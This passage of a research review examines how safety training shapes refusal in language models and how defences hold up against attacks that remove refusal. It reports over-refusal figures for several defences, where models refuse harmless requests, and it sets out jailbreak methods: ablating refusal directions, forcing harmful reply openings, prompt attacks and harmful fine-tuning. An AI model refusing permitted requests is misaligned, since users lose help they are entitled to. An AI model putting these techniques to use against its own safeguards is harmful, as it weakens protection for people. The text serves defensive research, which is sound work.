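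A simple example shows why more varied refusal openings might help. Suppose there are m equally common openings, each with its own shift in activation, and these shifts are equally long and at right angles to each other. The refusal direction is their average, and erasing it removes 1/m of each shift's squared length, which is 100% with one opening but only about 6% with 16. If there are two openings and one accounts for 80% of refusals, erasing the average removes 94% of the squared length of the common opening's shift and 6% of the rare one's. Real shifts probably overlap, in which case erasing their average would remove more.

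These experiments used one small model, and the training test had only 40 prompts. Labunets tested removing only one direction, so an attacker who removed several might still succeed. The derivation covers supervised training on the first token and may not apply to preference training or reinforcement learning. Labunets doubts that varied openings would be a complete defence.

The effect might also shrink in a larger dataset, though Labunets did not test this. The refusals came from a fixed pool, so a question's topic did not predict how the refusal opened. A model can memorise 40 such pairs, but with 100,000 it would do best to assign the same probabilities to the 16 openings after every harmful request, and one shared shift might be enough for that. Variety would then spread the change only if the opening depended on the request, for example with different wording for fraud and for weapons.

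### Why the change stays near the start of a reply

A change can be concentrated in a few tokens as well as in a few directions. Qi and colleagues compared the chat and base versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B on harmful answers to 330 instructions. At each token, they measured the KL divergence, which is zero when two models assign the same probabilities to the next token and grows as the probabilities differ more. The divergence was much larger over the first few tokens than later.

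Base models can apparently complete a refusal once it has been started. When Qi and colleagues began the base Llama model's replies with a refusal phrase, the share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. For Gemma, it fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. Safety training therefore needs to change little beyond the opening of a reply.

Ordinary training data also does little to change the model's behaviour beyond the start of a reply. Qi and colleagues point out that people rarely write examples that begin a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own replies, so once these all begin with a refusal, there are hardly any harmful continuations to penalise.

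The gradient W(p − e) applies at every token, but it is small when the model already expects the correct one. If the model gives that token a probability of 0.95, p − e has a length of at most 0.07, compared with at least 0.99 at a probability of 0.01. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) assume that the base model becomes almost certain of each next token once a reply is under way. They prove that, under this assumption and with a small enough learning rate, supervised training and DPO leave the probabilities of later tokens close to those of the base model.

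The paper's own measurements fit this assumption only loosely, because the base models' average probability for later tokens rose to only around 0.5. At 0.5, p − e still has a length of at least 0.5, and a reply has far more late tokens than early ones. The theorem therefore probably explains only part of the concentration.

Young (2026) reaches a similar result in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* for training that scores the harm of a whole reply. The gradient at a token equals the covariance between the reply's expected harm and the gradient of that token's log-probability. Once earlier tokens have settled whether the reply is harmful, the expected harm no longer varies with the next token, so the covariance is zero and so is the gradient.

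In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues argue instead that the training signal weakens with position itself, because later tokens depend on longer chains of computation and early tokens influence every later prediction. For an unexpected refusal late in a reply, Lyu and colleagues' theory implies a strong gradient, since the model gives that token a low probability, while Bach and colleagues' theory implies a weak one.

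Qi and colleagues' remedy comes close to testing this. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on ordinary instructions and 256 other examples, about half of which began with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and then switched to a refusal. The KL divergence rose at tokens deep into harmful answers. The success rate of attacks that force the start of a reply fell from 42–57% to 2.8–4.5%, and the model stayed almost as useful in general. Since so few examples had this effect, the model can probably learn late tokens quickly when it initially gives them low probability, which favours Lyu and colleagues' explanation.

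However, we can't decide between the accounts from success rates alone. Bach and colleagues penalized tokens that are more likely under the base model than under the tuned model, which reduced a similar attack's success rate from 23.0% to 0.5%. In the same test, the attack succeeded 0.8% of the time against Qi and colleagues' method.

The depth of the change also varies with how training proceeds. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares ordinary DPO with a version that trains in stages. The staged version suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as much in total and 2.7 times as much between tokens 20 and 100.

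*ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that writes an assessment before it commits to a decision. Training changed the model's probabilities throughout the assessment, most of all near the decision, and changed them little afterwards. This fits Young's result. The change may be concentrated at the start of ordinary refusals because that is where the model decides whether to refuse.

### Why training might start with the means

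Two more general results suggest that training would begin with a difference in means even without a stock opening. Im and Li (2024), in *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback*, studied DPO in a simplified setting. They changed only the final matrix W of Llama-2-7B, training the model to answer "Yes" to statements that fit a given persona and "No" to those that didn't.

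At the start of DPO, the model is identical to the reference copy that the loss compares it with, so every example has the same weight. Training adds the activation of each statement that fits to the vector for "Yes" and subtracts the activation of each statement that doesn't. With equal numbers of both, the total change is proportional to the difference between the two class means. The vector for "No" changes by the same amount in the opposite direction.

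If the two answers were "refuse" and "comply", and the two classes were harmful and harmless prompts, this first update would lie along the difference of means that defines the refusal direction. This application to refusal is an inference. In Im and Li's setting, nothing before W changes, so the activations stay fixed and the token's vector moves towards a difference in activations. In Labunets's derivation, activations move towards a token's vector. Ordinary fine-tuning can move both the activations and the token vectors.

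The result is exact only for the first step, because examples the model already gets right count for less in later steps. When the training data mixes several behaviours, the first update is proportional to the average of their mean differences. Suppose two kinds of harm have mean differences of (4, 0) and (0, 1), so the average is (2, 0.5). The improvement on each kind is proportional to the dot product of its mean difference with this average. That is 8 for the first and 0.5 for the second, so the first improves 16 times as much. In Im and Li's experiments, models did learn behaviours favoured in this way faster. If training stopped early, improvement on a subtle kind of harm could lag behind.

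Networks also tend to use low-order statistics before higher-order ones. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (Belrose, Pope and colleagues, 2024) explains this by writing the expected loss as a sum of terms, one for each moment of the data. Factorials in the denominators shrink the higher-order terms, so the mean and covariance should dominate until training makes the network sensitive to higher-order statistics.

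To test this, they trained image classifiers on ordinary photographs. They then edited images of one class to have the mean and covariance of another, using the same affine map that Singh and colleagues applied to activations. After about 1,000 training steps, one type of network assigned over 40% of the edited images to the class whose mean and covariance they had been given, compared with 10% by chance. Later in training, this share fell, often below chance.

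Language models learned in a similar order, matching the frequencies of single tokens before those of pairs. Belrose and colleagues prove that such frequencies are moments of the vectors that represent the text, so the share of refusals that start with "I" is also a first-order statistic.

Üre, Demir and Doğan (2026), in *Learning Beyond the Gaussian Data*, trained a small network to distinguish Gaussian data from data whose higher-order statistics, skewness and kurtosis, they could adjust directly. They also tested it on Gaussian data with the same mean and covariance as the second class. The network first learned to use the mean and covariance, and only later the skewness and kurtosis.

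The delay can shrink, though. In *Sliding Down the Stairs*, Bardone and Goldt (2024) studied a single artificial neuron with d inputs. The neuron needs about d log² d examples to find a direction that shows up in the covariance, and on the order of d³ to find one that shows up only in higher-order statistics. But if the hidden variables behind the two directions are correlated, d log² d examples are enough for both. Features in a language model may well be correlated in this way, which would weaken the preference for low-order statistics.

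These studies trained networks from scratch, so they are indirect evidence about fine-tuning. Still, base models already seem to represent harmful and harmless prompts with different means. A short run of safety training could remove most of its loss by using that difference, which would leave little loss to drive any other change.

### Different shortcuts, different remedies

All these explanations are compatible with the idea that fine-tuning makes the easiest change that lowers the loss, and slows down once little loss is left. They differ on what makes a change easy, so they suggest different remedies.

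| What makes the change easy | Remedy it suggests | Evidence for the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals share a first word (Labunets) | Vary the openings | 40 chemistry questions, one small model |
| The base model can finish a refusal itself (Qi, Lyu) | Train on refusals that begin partway through a harmful answer | Lower attack success in Llama-2-7B-Chat |
| The signal weakens with position (Bach) | Add a penalty that reaches later tokens | Lower attack success in Llama-2-7B-Chat |
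| Early tokens settle the harm (Young) | Score later tokens separately (an inference) | Not tested here |
| The class means already differ (Im and Li, Belrose) | Use harmful and harmless prompts with similar means (an inference) | Not tested on refusal |

Fixing one shortcut may not fix the others. If a model's refusals have 16 equally common openings, the first token may still determine whether it refuses, so an attack that forces the start of its reply could still work. Qi and colleagues' examples teach a model to refuse late in a reply, but if all those refusals begin with "I cannot", training still pushes each one along the vector for "I". One direction might then still control refusal, but at more points in the reply.

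Even with varied openings and late refusals, the model could still use the difference in means between harmful and harmless prompts as a cue. Pairing harmful and harmless prompts with the same topic and similar wording would make this cue less useful. A more direct approach is to erase the refusal direction during training, so that the model has to learn to refuse without it.

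## Does training with the refusal direction removed make refusal sturdier?

When researchers remove the refusal direction from a model's activations during training, the model at first answers harmful prompts, so the loss is high. Training can then lower the loss only by making refusal depend on something other than that direction.

Domain adaptation suggests how a model could still refuse selectively without the refusal direction, though applying it here is an inference. If the activations for harmful and harmless prompts matched fully, the model couldn't refuse only the harmful ones, so a model that learns to do this must have created or found another difference between them. The difference could be in the means, along another direction or at another token or layer, or in the spread or shape of the distributions.

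If developers ablate the refusal direction only on harmful prompts during training, the network could learn to refuse whenever the component along that direction is exactly zero. It would then pass a test on ablated harmful prompts, but it would also refuse ablated harmless prompts.

### Three training objectives

The earliest of the three methods came from a study of jailbreaks. *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) compared harmful prompts with versions rewritten to get past refusal. On average, successful rewrites moved the activations roughly opposite to the refusal direction, and restoring the lost component mostly stopped the attacks from working. Removing the direction during training could therefore simulate many attacks without the computation needed to generate them.

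Their method, ReFAT, minimises

L = −p E[log P(refusal | x, h − r)] − (1 − p) E[log P(refusal | x, h)] − E[log P(answer | x′, h′)]

where x is a harmful prompt with activations h, x′ is a harmless one with activations h′, and r is the refusal direction. With p = ½, the model has to refuse without the signal half of the time. Subtracting r only translates the harmful activations, so their scatter remains and no telltale zero appears. Because activations change during training, Yu and colleagues recompute r every four steps.

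DeepRefusal, from Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, uses one direction computed before training. It ablates this direction at random, drawing once for each layer and once for each token, both with probability p. An activation loses the direction only if both draws select it, so at p = 0.5 this happens to a quarter of them. The method also borrows Qi and colleagues' idea of training on refusals that begin partway through a harmful answer:

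L = −α E[log P(refusal | x, harmful opening, h*)] − (1 − α) E[log P(correct reply | x, h*)]

Here h* stands for the randomly ablated activations, α is 0.2, and the second term covers both harmful and harmless prompts. Because the harmless prompts are ablated too, the model can't use ablation as a sign of harm.

A fixed direction could be easy to evade. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* describes a similar problem in training against a frozen linear probe for harm. The model learned to move its activations across the probe's boundary with a mean shift, but its replies stayed largely harmful and its activations still encoded harm linearly.

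Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, make redundancy the explicit aim. A fail-closed system denies access when part of it breaks, like a door that stays locked in a power cut. They want refusal to survive the loss of any one direction, and train for this in a loop:

1. Find a direction that stops the current model from refusing when removed and makes it refuse when added.
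2. Add it to the list of directions from earlier rounds.
3. Remove every direction on the list from the activations of harmful prompts, and train the model to refuse anyway.
4. Alongside this, train on harmless prompts with nothing removed, keeping the model's predictions close to those of the original.
5. Return to step 1 with the retrained model.

They run ten rounds and keep the version with the lowest attack success rate on 50 held-out harmful prompts. If the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the listed directions, the loss in each round is

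L = −E[log P(refusal | x, h − QQᵀh)] + λ E[KL(original ‖ tuned)]

with λ = 1. The second term is the KL divergence on harmless prompts. Since only harmful prompts lose the directions, the loophole is open here.

### Attacks through the prompt

To show what the removal contributes, Yu and colleagues also trained models on the same data without removing the refusal direction. The table shows the average success rate of four kinds of prompt attack.

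| Model | Original | Ordinary refusal training | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 16.6% | 16.5% | 7.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 70.9% | 41.6% | 18.4% |
| Gemma-7B | 34.8% | 26.5% | 9.2% |

The attacks that still worked on Llama often led it to reply in another language or in slang. Yu and colleagues suspect that their refusal direction didn't cover these cases because they computed it from instructions in a narrower style. *LEACE* has a similar problem with subgroups, since matching the means for one population leaves differences within parts of it.

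DeepRefusal's results against prompt attacks are more uneven. An attack that hides harmful requests in code succeeded 87.1% of the time against the original Llama-3-8B and 0.2% of the time after DeepRefusal training. On Mistral-7B, the same attack's success rate fell only from 86.5% to 73.5%.

Xie and colleagues also trained Llama-3-8B without the harmful openings. Ablating the refusal direction still didn't work on this model, but the success rate of one prompt attack rose from 2% to 50%, and that of forcing the start of the reply rose from 0.4% to 83.7%. Random ablation during training was therefore enough to resist ablation during testing, but resistance to some other attacks depended on the harmful openings.

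Coalson and Hong tested six prompt attacks on five models. The average attack success rate was 28.4% for the original models and 1.6% after fail-closed training. It was 3.3% for DeepRefusal and 2.1% for latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's activations in whatever way most encourages a harmful answer and trains the model to resist. The difference between 1.6% and 2.1% narrowly missed statistical significance, so the main advantage of fail-closed training over latent adversarial training is that the models stayed more useful. Despite the low average, one attack still succeeded 21.5% of the time on Gemma-2-9B after fail-closed training.

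Forcing the start of the reply requires more control than an ordinary user has, so Coalson and Hong tested this attack separately. Its average success rate over the five models fell from 49.6% to 21.7%. Three ended at or below 5.5%, but Llama-3-8B remained at 83.5% to 87.5%, close to the 83.7% that Xie and colleagues found for the same model without harmful openings. Learning to refuse without the refusal direction doesn't teach at least this model to refuse late in a reply.

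### Changes made inside the model

All three methods make ablation much less effective. With ReFAT, ablation's success rate fell from 53.3% to 10.4% on Llama-3-8B, from 85.6% to 21.1% on Mistral-7B and from 92.8% to 18.8% on Gemma-7B. Ordinary refusal training left it at 50.8%, 70.0% and 44.2%. In Yu and colleagues' examples, ablation still made the ReFAT-trained Llama open its reply in a friendly tone, as it did with the original, but the model then declined.

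Figures from different laboratories are hard to compare, even for the same model. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B gave harmful answers after researchers ablated a difference-of-means direction.

| Further training | Yu and colleagues | Xie and colleagues | Coalson and Hong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 92.5% | 92.0% |
| Latent adversarial training | 45.0% | 91.0% | 51.5% |
| Refusals that begin partway through a harmful answer | – | 77.7% | 2.0% |
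| ReFAT | 10.4% | – | – |
| DeepRefusal | – | 0.2% | 16.0% |
| Fail-closed alignment | – | – | 0.0% |

The groups used different test prompts, judges and versions of ablation, and some trained the comparison models themselves. Each new method looks best in the paper that introduced it. Coalson and Hong left ReFAT out because it has no official code and they couldn't reliably reproduce its results. When Xie and colleagues recomputed the direction during training, as ReFAT does, ablation succeeded 75.8% of the time. But their version also lost its resistance to forced openings, so something else may have gone wrong in that run.

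Llama-2-7B was an exception in Xie and colleagues' results. After DeepRefusal training, which removes a fixed direction, it completely resisted ablation of the original model's refusal direction. But when they computed a new direction from the trained model and removed that one, the model gave harmful answers to 36.9% of requests. Training seems to have moved part of the refusal signal to a new direction, which ablation could still remove.

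Fail-closed training repeats the search to prevent this. In Llama-3-8B, removing all ten directions the search found raised the attack success rate from 0% to 1%. Coalson and Hong compared this with a version of the training that removed only the newest direction in each round, so the model could fall back on older ones. That version also produced several directions that could each trigger refusal when added, but removing all ten raised its attack success rate to 97%.

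A model with several refusal directions therefore doesn't necessarily have backups. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), Joad and colleagues' study of 11 kinds of refusal, supports this. Each kind had its own direction, but ablating a single direction built from prompts of all 11 kinds reduced refusals broadly across them.

The test with ten directions is somewhat easy, because the model had trained against the removal of those ten. Removing a direction computed from the finished model is a harder test. In Llama-3-8B, removing a new difference of means still produced no harmful answers, but removing a direction found by optimisation made 17.0% of answers harmful. Averaged over both kinds of direction and four models, 2.5% of answers were harmful, compared with 75.4% for the original models. Coalson and Hong removed these new directions one at a time, so removing several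 together might weaken refusal more.

They also switched off neurons that seemed to matter for safety but not for ordinary tasks. In three of the four original models, this raised attack success rates to at least 85% while reducing accuracy on general tests by less than 8%. After fail-closed training, reaching that rate required an accuracy loss of about 19%. Some of the redundancy seems to help against a kind of damage that the training didn't use.

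### When disturbing activations concentrates refusal

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) found that latent adversarial training concentrated refusal in fewer directions, although they had expected the disturbances to spread it over more. They compared three versions of Llama-2-7B: the ordinary chat model, one with latent adversarial training, and one trained against disturbances to its embeddings, the vectors that represent the input tokens. For each version, they paired harmful with harmless prompts, subtracted one activation from the other, and measured how much of the variance in these differences lay along the leading directions.

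| Version of Llama-2-7B | Variance in the first two components | Harmful requests refused after ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat model | 54% | 20.4% |
| Adversarial training on embeddings | 49% | 38.1% |
| Latent adversarial training | 74% | 16.9% |

Each refusal rate was measured after ablating the model's own refusal direction. Training on embeddings clearly helped against this attack, but latent adversarial training did not. We can't conclude that latent adversarial training made the model weaker than the ordinary one, because the confidence intervals for 16.9% and 20.4% overlap. The direction from the latent adversarial model was also the most effective one tested on all three versions of the model. This fits Abbas and colleagues' explanation that refusal had become easier to capture in a single vector.

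An online summary of the work, *Latent Adversarial Training (LAT) Improves the Representation of Refusal*, calls the encoding "more distributed", which is hard to reconcile with the paper's figures. The study covers one model and an early version of the method that didn't target particular harmful answers. Coalson and Hong tested a targeted version and found that ablating a difference of means succeeded only 7% of the time on Llama-2-7B.

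The difference between the methods may come from what they remove, though this is an inference. A disturbance chosen to raise the loss can push activations against the refusal direction without removing it. The model could then resist by strengthening the same signal, which would leave refusal just as dependent on it. ReFAT and the fail-closed loop prevent this by erasing whatever lies along the direction or by recomputing the direction as it grows.

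A model can also resist ablation without having its refusal mechanism retrained. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) describes a defence that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added "decoy" parameters. On Llama-3-8B, it cut the success rate of standard ablation from 85% to 1.8%. If the decoys work by misleading the search for a refusal direction, as their name suggests, the model may still depend on one signal to refuse. A low success rate for ablation can therefore mean either that refusal has backups or that the attack removed the wrong direction.

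### The cost in refused harmless requests

Xie and colleagues measured the side effects by varying how often DeepRefusal ablates activations in Llama-3-8B. They tested over-refusal on 200 harmless prompts from collections of risky-sounding requests.

| Ablation probability p | Attack success after ablation | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.7% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 79.7% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 73.5% | 23.5% |
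| 0.5 | 3.3% | 28.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.0% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 0.0% | 49.5% |

Nearly all the protection appears between 0.3 and 0.5, where over-refusal rises by only 5 points. Going from 0.5 to 1 raises over-refusal by another 21 points but adds almost no protection. The reason for the abrupt change is unclear. Perhaps rare ablation leaves enough of the old signal elsewhere in the network for the model to keep using it.

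How often models refuse harmless prompts also varies between models. With DeepRefusal, Mistral-7B refused 8.5% of them, compared with 33.0% after ordinary refusal training on the same data. Gemma-7B refused more with DeepRefusal (30.5%) than after ordinary training (20.0%). ReFAT seems to cause fewer such refusals. On a test of harmless prompts that sound harmful, the share that Yu and colleagues' models answered rose from 97.2% to 97.6% for Llama, but fell from 92.4% to 88.4% for Mistral and from 89.2% to 88.7% for Gemma.

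After fail-closed training, models answered 88.5% of harmless prompts on average, compared with 70.5% to 77.8% for the competing defences. This average gives equal weight to ordinary requests and to harmless ones that sound risky. Training raised the refusal rate from 1.6% to 2.5% on ordinary requests and from 7.6% to 20.4% on risky-sounding ones. Llama-2-7B did worst, answering 46% of the risky-sounding prompts, down from 72% before training. On a newer model, Granite-4.1-8B, 99.8% of harmless prompts were answered after fail-closed training and 64.9% after DeepRefusal. Prompt attacks on that model succeeded slightly less often with DeepRefusal (0.7%) than with fail-closed training (1.9%).

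The most extreme trade-off comes from a method that trains on attack prompts and doesn't remove any direction. R2D2 keeps a pool of attacks and updates them against the model as it learns. Its loss has three terms:

L = L(ordinary instructions) + ½L(away from harmful replies) + ½L(towards a fixed refusal)

In *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*, Lan, Li and colleagues (2026) followed one Mistral-7B model through this training and tested it with a fixed set of attacks and with new attacks made for each checkpoint.

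| Training step | Success of fixed attacks | Success of new attacks | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 250 | 3.5% | 41.5% | 66.4% |
| 500 | 25.0% | 61.3% | 22.8% |

At step 50, the model looked perfectly safe but answered none of 60 everyday requests helpfully. By step 500, 87% of its replies to these requests were at least partly helpful, but most new attacks worked. At the same step, a model that Lan and colleagues fine-tuned only on ordinary instructions refused 7.6% of the risky-sounding harmless prompts, and the fixed attacks succeeded against it 57.8% of the time.

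In their ablation experiments, removing three directions from the R2D2 model at step 500 made it refuse almost everything. The success rate of the fixed attacks fell from 25% to zero, and refusals of harmless prompts rose from 22.8% to 96.8%. Lan and colleagues argue that evidence of fail-closed redundancy would need to show that, after the removal, the model still refuses harmful requests and still helps with harmless ones.

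The ablation results for ReFAT, DeepRefusal and fail-closed alignment cover only the first of these. Their over-refusal figures come from models with nothing removed. This gap matters most for fail-closed alignment, because its training included no harmless prompts run under ablation. If its models learned to treat missing directions as a sign of harm, they would refuse harmless requests under ablation as well. A developer who only wants to make tampering useless might still accept that, but the models wouldn't have gained a second way of recognising harm.

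### More mean directions or a different shape?

Refusal that survives ablation could depend on further differences in means or on differences in spread and shape. Extra mean directions may offer less protection than they seem to. Suppose, for example, that a model holds two independent numbers for each prompt and refuses if either exceeds 3. Each number follows a bell curve with variance 1, centred on 4 for harmful prompts and on 0 for harmless ones. The model refuses 97.5% of harmful prompts, and if someone erases one of the numbers, it still refuses 84%.

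But the difference in means is the vector (4, 4), and ablating that direction replaces the first number with half the difference between the two, and the second with the negative of that. These values centre on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.7, so they almost never reach 3 and refusal disappears, even though it would survive the loss of either number alone.

Two classes have only one difference of means at any given token and layer, so redundancy against ablation must have another source. The direction could vary across tokens or layers, so that removing one vector everywhere misses part of the signal. A later layer could produce a new signal only when the original one is missing. Or refusal could depend on the spread or shape of the activation distribution.

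Coalson and Hong's results leave all three possibilities open. In Llama-3-8B, the first five directions from the loop were active on harmful prompts, while the last five had an average cosine similarity near zero with the activations. Coalson and Hong suggest that later rounds may have produced nonlinear mechanisms, which a search for directions can't capture. Training that changed the shape of the harmful activations would fit the near-zero cosines, but so would a linear signal that appears only after the other directions are removed. The new direction that DeepRefusal produced in Llama-2-7B is a clearer case of one mean difference partly replacing another.

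Lan and colleagues measured how many directions R2D2 uses, but only for means. They computed differences of means at several tokens and layers, stacked them in a matrix, and calculated its effective rank:

effective rank = exp(−Σ qᵢ log qᵢ)

where qᵢ is the share of the matrix's total squared size along its i-th main direction. Two equal shares give an effective rank of 2, and shares of 95% and 5% give 1.22. The measured values stayed between 1.23 and 1.27 throughout, for R2D2 and for ordinary fine-tuning. The direction that best controlled refusal moved from late in the R2D2 network to its first layer, but the set of mean differences remained nearly one-dimensional. R2D2 trains towards a single fixed refusal, so this also fits Labunets's link between repetitive openings and concentrated change. Differences from layers with long activations dominate such a matrix, however, and could hide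 variety in the others.

The amount of rotation did not explain robustness either. By step 500, the leading directions had turned by up to 53 degrees under ordinary fine-tuning and up to 43 degrees under R2D2, yet the model with ordinary fine-tuning was easier to attack.

None of these papers compares the covariance, skewness or kurtosis of harmful activations before and after training. Abbas and colleagues come closest. If d is a harmful activation minus an independently chosen harmless one, then

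E[ddᵀ] = rrᵀ + Σ(harmful) + Σ(harmless)

Their analysis of paired differences therefore includes the covariances of both classes, and the mean difference r unless they subtracted it first. Latent adversarial training raised the second component's share of the variance from about 5% to 20%. Since r accounts for only one direction, a second large component probably reflects more scatter along another direction in one or both classes, though it could also come from two kinds of harmful prompt with different means. Either way, the model with the larger second component resisted ablation no better than the ordinary chat model.

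## What lasts when the model is trained further?

Companies and hobbyists often fine-tune a chat model on their own data after its developer has finished safety training. This can weaken refusal even when the new data contain nothing harmful. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained two chat models on three harmless tasks in turn: writing code, summarising German text and answering science questions. Averaged over all six task orders, the share of harmful requests answered rose from 52.1% to 68.7% for Mistral-7B and from 5.8% to 33.5% for Llama-3-8B.

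The order of the tasks made a large difference. Llama's figure rose only to 10.4% after training on science questions when they came first, but it averaged 47.7% at the end of sequences in which they came last. Three rounds of training on code alone raised the figure by 17.5 points for Mistral and 22.9 for Llama, so the damage didn't require a variety of tasks.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also tried two ways of protecting refusal. Both mix 500 safety examples into the 5,000 examples for each task. In the first, the model trains on ready-made refusals and helpful answers. In the second, called distillation, it learns to reproduce the original model's token scores on the same examples. The table gives averages over three of the six orders.

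| Model | Further training | Harmful requests answered | Risky-sounding harmless requests refused | Cosine with original refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | None | 52.1% | 13.0% | 1 |
| Mistral-7B | Tasks only | 69.6% | 3.9% | 0.737 |
| Mistral-7B | Tasks and safety examples | 1.0% | 66.4% | 0.718 |
| Mistral-7B | Tasks and distillation | 46.7% | 18.1% | 0.976 |
| Llama-3-8B | None | 5.8% | 72.4% | 1 |
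| Llama-3-8B | Tasks only | 38.3% | 11.1% | 0.891 |
| Llama-3-8B | Tasks and safety examples | 1.2% | 77.2% | 0.827 |
| Llama-3-8B | Tasks and distillation | 4.9% | 74.9% | 0.995 |

After training on the tasks alone, both models refused fewer requests of every kind, including harmless ones that sound risky. A rough calculation suggests that they could still distinguish these from harmful requests. The calculation assumes that refusal scores for each kind of request follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that the model refuses when a score passes a threshold. In Llama, the average score for harmful requests fell from 1.57 above the threshold to 0.30 above it, while the average for risky-sounding harmless requests fell from 0.59 above to 1.22 below. The gap between the averages grew from 0.98 to 1.52. In Mistral, it grew from 1.07 to 1.25.

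The damage to the model's behaviour therefore looks much like a constant shift towards answering. The calculation is approximate because the figures for harmful requests count harmful answers, not missing refusals.

### Is the loss a reversal?

A constant shift would not change the refusal direction, measured as a difference of means. But training on the tasks alone shortened this difference by 12% in Llama and 28% in Mistral, and also turned it. Together, these changes reduced its component along the original direction to about 78% of its earlier size in Llama and 53% in Mistral.

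How much of the original mean difference a model keeps is a poor guide to whether it still refuses. The models that also trained on safety examples kept about 75% and 61% of it and answered almost no harmful requests, so losing part of the difference does not by itself explain the lost refusals. In Mistral, distillation preserved the direction almost perfectly, and it also preserved most of the original model's willingness to answer harmful requests.

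The safety examples also changed what refusal depended on. In Llama, ablating the model's own refusal direction removed 65% of refusals after training on the tasks alone, but only 6% after training with safety examples. Refusal can apparently become hard to ablate even when no directions are removed during training. But over-refusal also increased, with Llama's refusal rate on a second test of harmless requests rising from 4.8% to 24.9%.

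*A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (Poppi and Lukas, 2026) provides better evidence for a reversal. Poppi and Lukas suggest that long early training gives a model its dominant behaviour and that safety training moves it only a short way from there, so later fine-tuning would tend to pull it back. To test this, they used the model's training history to define a "reversion direction" and measured how closely the drift in activations followed it. The cosine between the two was 0.429 after the first update and 0.647 by step 20.

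All 24 measured cosines exceeded the 99th percentile for random directions. That threshold is low, because two random directions in 2,048 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. A cosine of 0.647 is far higher, but it still means that only 42% of the drift's squared length lies along the reversion direction.

As a stronger test, Poppi and Lukas also blocked movement along this direction during fine-tuning. Harmfulness fell from 19.0% to 8.5%, with little loss in task performance. Movement along the reversion direction therefore seems to cause some of the safety loss in their setup. However, the final cosine was −0.211 rather than zero, so the intervention may have both stopped the drift and pushed the model away from its earlier state. They don't claim that this is the only direction that matters for safety.

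Two studies of model weights give reasons to doubt that safety lies along a single direction. In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues defined an alignment direction as the difference between the weights of an aligned and an unaligned model. They found that changes perpendicular to it quickly damage safety, so a model can become unsafe without moving back toward the unaligned weights. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) concluded that safety doesn't have its own set of directions in the weights, separate from general learning.

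### Behaviour can change while the edit stays

In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether a behaviour caused by an edit can change without the edit being reversed. They edited the weights of five chat models to remove the refusal direction, then checked whether routine fine-tuning would bring refusal back, so the experiment examined the recovery of safety rather than its loss.

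The edit cut the average refusal rate on harmful requests from 90% to 6%. Supervised fine-tuning on general instructions raised it to 61%, although only about 0.1% of the examples were refusals. In one of the five models, refusal returned completely. After reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on scores for its own replies, the rate was only 7%. The two kinds of training used different data, so these results don't show that either method undoes less of the edit than the other.

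The edit stayed almost intact. Supervised fine-tuning restored, on average, only about 1% of the strength that the edit had removed along the refusal direction. Across all 20 runs, which included a second edit that shortened the models' replies, the average recovery was 0.4%. By a separate measure that compares the whole weight matrices, fine-tuning never reversed more than 0.79% of an edit. Recovery of behaviour did not correlate significantly with recovery of the weights. The models must have started refusing again by some other route. Glass and colleagues didn't identify that route or test whether the old direction still controlled the refusals that returned.

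If a model can regain refusal without undoing the edit that removed it, it can plausibly also lose refusal without undoing the safety training that produced it. This is an inference, but the earlier toy model shows how it could happen. There, safety training moved harmless prompts to 2 and harmful ones to 4, and a later unit refused above 3. If further training raised that threshold to 5, the model would answer every prompt, even though its activations stayed where safety training had put them.

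### Holding the refusal directions still

Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, studied a harsher case, in which someone fine-tunes a model on ten harmful examples. They describe refusal with several directions instead of one, and compare the set before and after training by

drift = 1 − (1/k) ‖B₀ᵀBₜ‖*

The k columns of B₀ span the old refusal directions, and the k columns of Bₜ span the new ones. Within each matrix, the columns are perpendicular unit vectors. The norm adds up the cosines of the angles between the two sets, so the drift is 0 if the sets span the same space and 1 if they are completely perpendicular. Two planes that share one direction and are otherwise perpendicular have a drift of ½.

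In Llama-3.1-8B, the drift increased steadily during this training. Harmful prompts also activated the old refusal directions less and less, and the updates acted increasingly along those directions. Asif and Amiri conclude that fine-tuning moves prompts away from the structure behind refusal and also displaces that structure. All these measures changed along with the number of harmful answers, so we can't tell from them which change caused those answers.

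Their remedy keeps the original weights frozen, trains small edits to the activations, and penalises any part of an edit that lies along the refusal directions:

L = L(task) + λ E‖P(h̃ − h)‖²

Here h and h̃ are the activations before and after the edit, P keeps only the part along the refusal directions, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. After ordinary fine-tuning on the ten examples, Llama answered 69% to 75% of harmful requests, depending on the test. With the penalty, it answered 2% or less, but its accuracy on school mathematics was lower, at 67% compared with 76%.

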